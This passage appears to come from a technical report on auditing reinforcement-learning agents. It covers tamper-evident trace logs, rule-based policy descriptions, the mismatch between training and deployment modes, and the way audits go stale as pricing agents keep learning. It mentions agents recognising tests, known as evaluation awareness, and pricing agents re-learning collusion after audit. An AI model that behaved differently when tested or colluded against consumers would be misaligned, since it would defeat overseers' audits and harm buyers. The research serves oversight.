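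Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing an old record invalidates everything after it. A second program re-ran the recorded actions from the recorded starting conditions and checked that the results exactly matched the recorded ones. All 2.9 million checks passed. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a trace, the program rejected the copy at the first step.

These checks prove that nobody edited the records afterwards and that the environment reproduces them, but not that the recording program logged what actually happened. Hashes can also differ for harmless reasons. An early version of Liu's system included an annotation in the hash, so two runs with identical training produced different hashes.

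To describe the policies, Liu divided each state variable into four ranges, which gives 256 cells for CartPole. An action became a rule for a cell if the agent took it there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. Liu then compared two CartPole agents. They shared 58% of the rules that either had, and their rules never conflicted. But on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's runs, the two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would produce with two possible actions.

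Liu suggests that the cells are too coarse, so two agents can share a rule for a cell and still disagree on most states inside it. The rules also come from training logs, so they partly describe earlier versions of each policy. The agreement figure comes from a single pair of agents that tended to visit different states. In the states from one agent's runs, the other chose the same action 4,994 times out of 5,000. The experiment therefore shows that agents with similar rules can behave differently, but not how often they do.

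On Acrobot, the networks chose actions at random during training but always took their most probable action when deployed. All eight failed every test episode when taking the most probable action, scoring −500, the worst possible score, although the best of them averaged −332 when choosing at random. An auditor who queries the network in the wrong mode is therefore examining a different policy from the deployed one, as in the Crazy Climber experiment.

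The mismatch affected the descriptions too. Liu combined the rules of all eight Acrobot agents into one policy. Where the rules conflicted, the policy either followed the rule with the most consistent record or picked one at random:

| Rules based on | Most consistent rule | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices during training | −443 | −187 |
| Most probable actions | −142 | −234 |

Following the most consistent rule was worse than picking at random when the rules came from training, but better when they matched deployment. CartPole was an exception, where the rules from training did slightly better (206 against 191). These scores measure the combined policy's performance, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately the rules describe each agent.

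A description can also cover more of an agent's behavior while becoming less accurate. When Liu forced the CartPole agents to follow their own rules during training, the average share of test steps covered by rules rose from 48% to 76%, but the networks' agreement with the rules on those steps fell from 89% to 68%.

Behavioural testing avoids the question of whether the tested model matches the deployed one if the tester uses the deployed system itself. If the owner supplies a copy for testing, the tester has the same problem as the structural auditor. Testing the deployed system does not remove evaluation awareness, though, since the agent may still recognise the test.

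### When the policy keeps learning

The structural audits in the earlier sections all assume a frozen policy. Calvano and colleagues tested what happens when learning continues. They took pricing agents that had finished training, gave them new partners, and switched off random experiments but left learning on. The average Collusion Index fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose and, in less than a tenth of the original learning time, settled somewhat below its original level. When they switched the random experiments back on, the index returned to its original level.

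An auditor who froze the new pairs of agents on their first day would have found nearly competitive prices, as in the re-pairing tests with learning off. That result would have been correct that day but become wrong as the agents adapted, and a competition authority might have closed its case based on it.

The audit lapses sooner when the firms change their prices more often. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* argues that the frozen policy is the one that matters, because the agents in this experiment needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again and lost profit in the meantime. This is convincing for a shop that reprices every morning, since 20,000 periods would take 55 years. It is less convincing for a firm that reprices every second, since the same number of periods would take five and a half hours.

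In principle, an auditor could treat what the agent learns as part of its memory and include it in the state. But each pricing agent's table has 3,375 entries, each with a huge number of possible values, so there would be too many states to enumerate.

Repeating the audit is more practical, at least for agents with tables. In each period, a table-based agent updates the entry for one price in one state, so at most one arrow in the joint graph changes. The auditor can query both policies again in that state and recompute the attractors. Skipping this repeat audit would be risky, because a single changed arrow can change the outcome. If the robot's arrow from state 3 moves from state 1 to state 4, the whole working loop joins the trap's basin. A change in state 7 doesn't affect a robot that starts in state 1, because the robot never reaches that state.

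A single training step adjusts many of a neural network's weights and can change its response in any state. The auditor then has to query every reachable state again. The largest chain in the 2022 study of COOL-MC took 70 minutes to build and check, so an agent that learns every hour would change again before such an audit finished.

The owner can keep the deployed agent matched to the audited model by training a separate copy and releasing it in versions, each frozen until the next. At 70 minutes per audit, auditing weekly releases would take about 61 hours of computing a year. But the deployed agent cannot adapt between releases.

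Delgrange calls training first and verifying later "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" when environments and goals change. He proposes a verifier that runs alongside the agent and rejects risky updates. For example, if traffic in a warehouse changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could block an update and direct the agent to collect more data. One existing approach, safe policy improvement, accepts an update only if it improves the policy under every model that fits the data. According to Delgrange, this approach needs a lot of data and does not scale to general state spaces. His paper sets out a research agenda and has no experiments, so it does not indicate what resources continuous verification would need.

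Behavioural test results go out of date in the same way, because failure-free runs of last week's policy do not establish a failure rate for this week's. In the earlier example of one-minute runs on a hundred copies, it took three weeks to show that the failure rate was below one in a million. With weekly releases, the tester could complete only a third of those runs on each version, and could show at best that its failure rate was below three in a million.

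Deployment records do not go out of date in this way, because new ones always come from the current policy. The regret test for sellers uses such records and does not require a frozen policy. But if a new version has become dangerous, auditors will see it in the records only after the agent has done something wrong.
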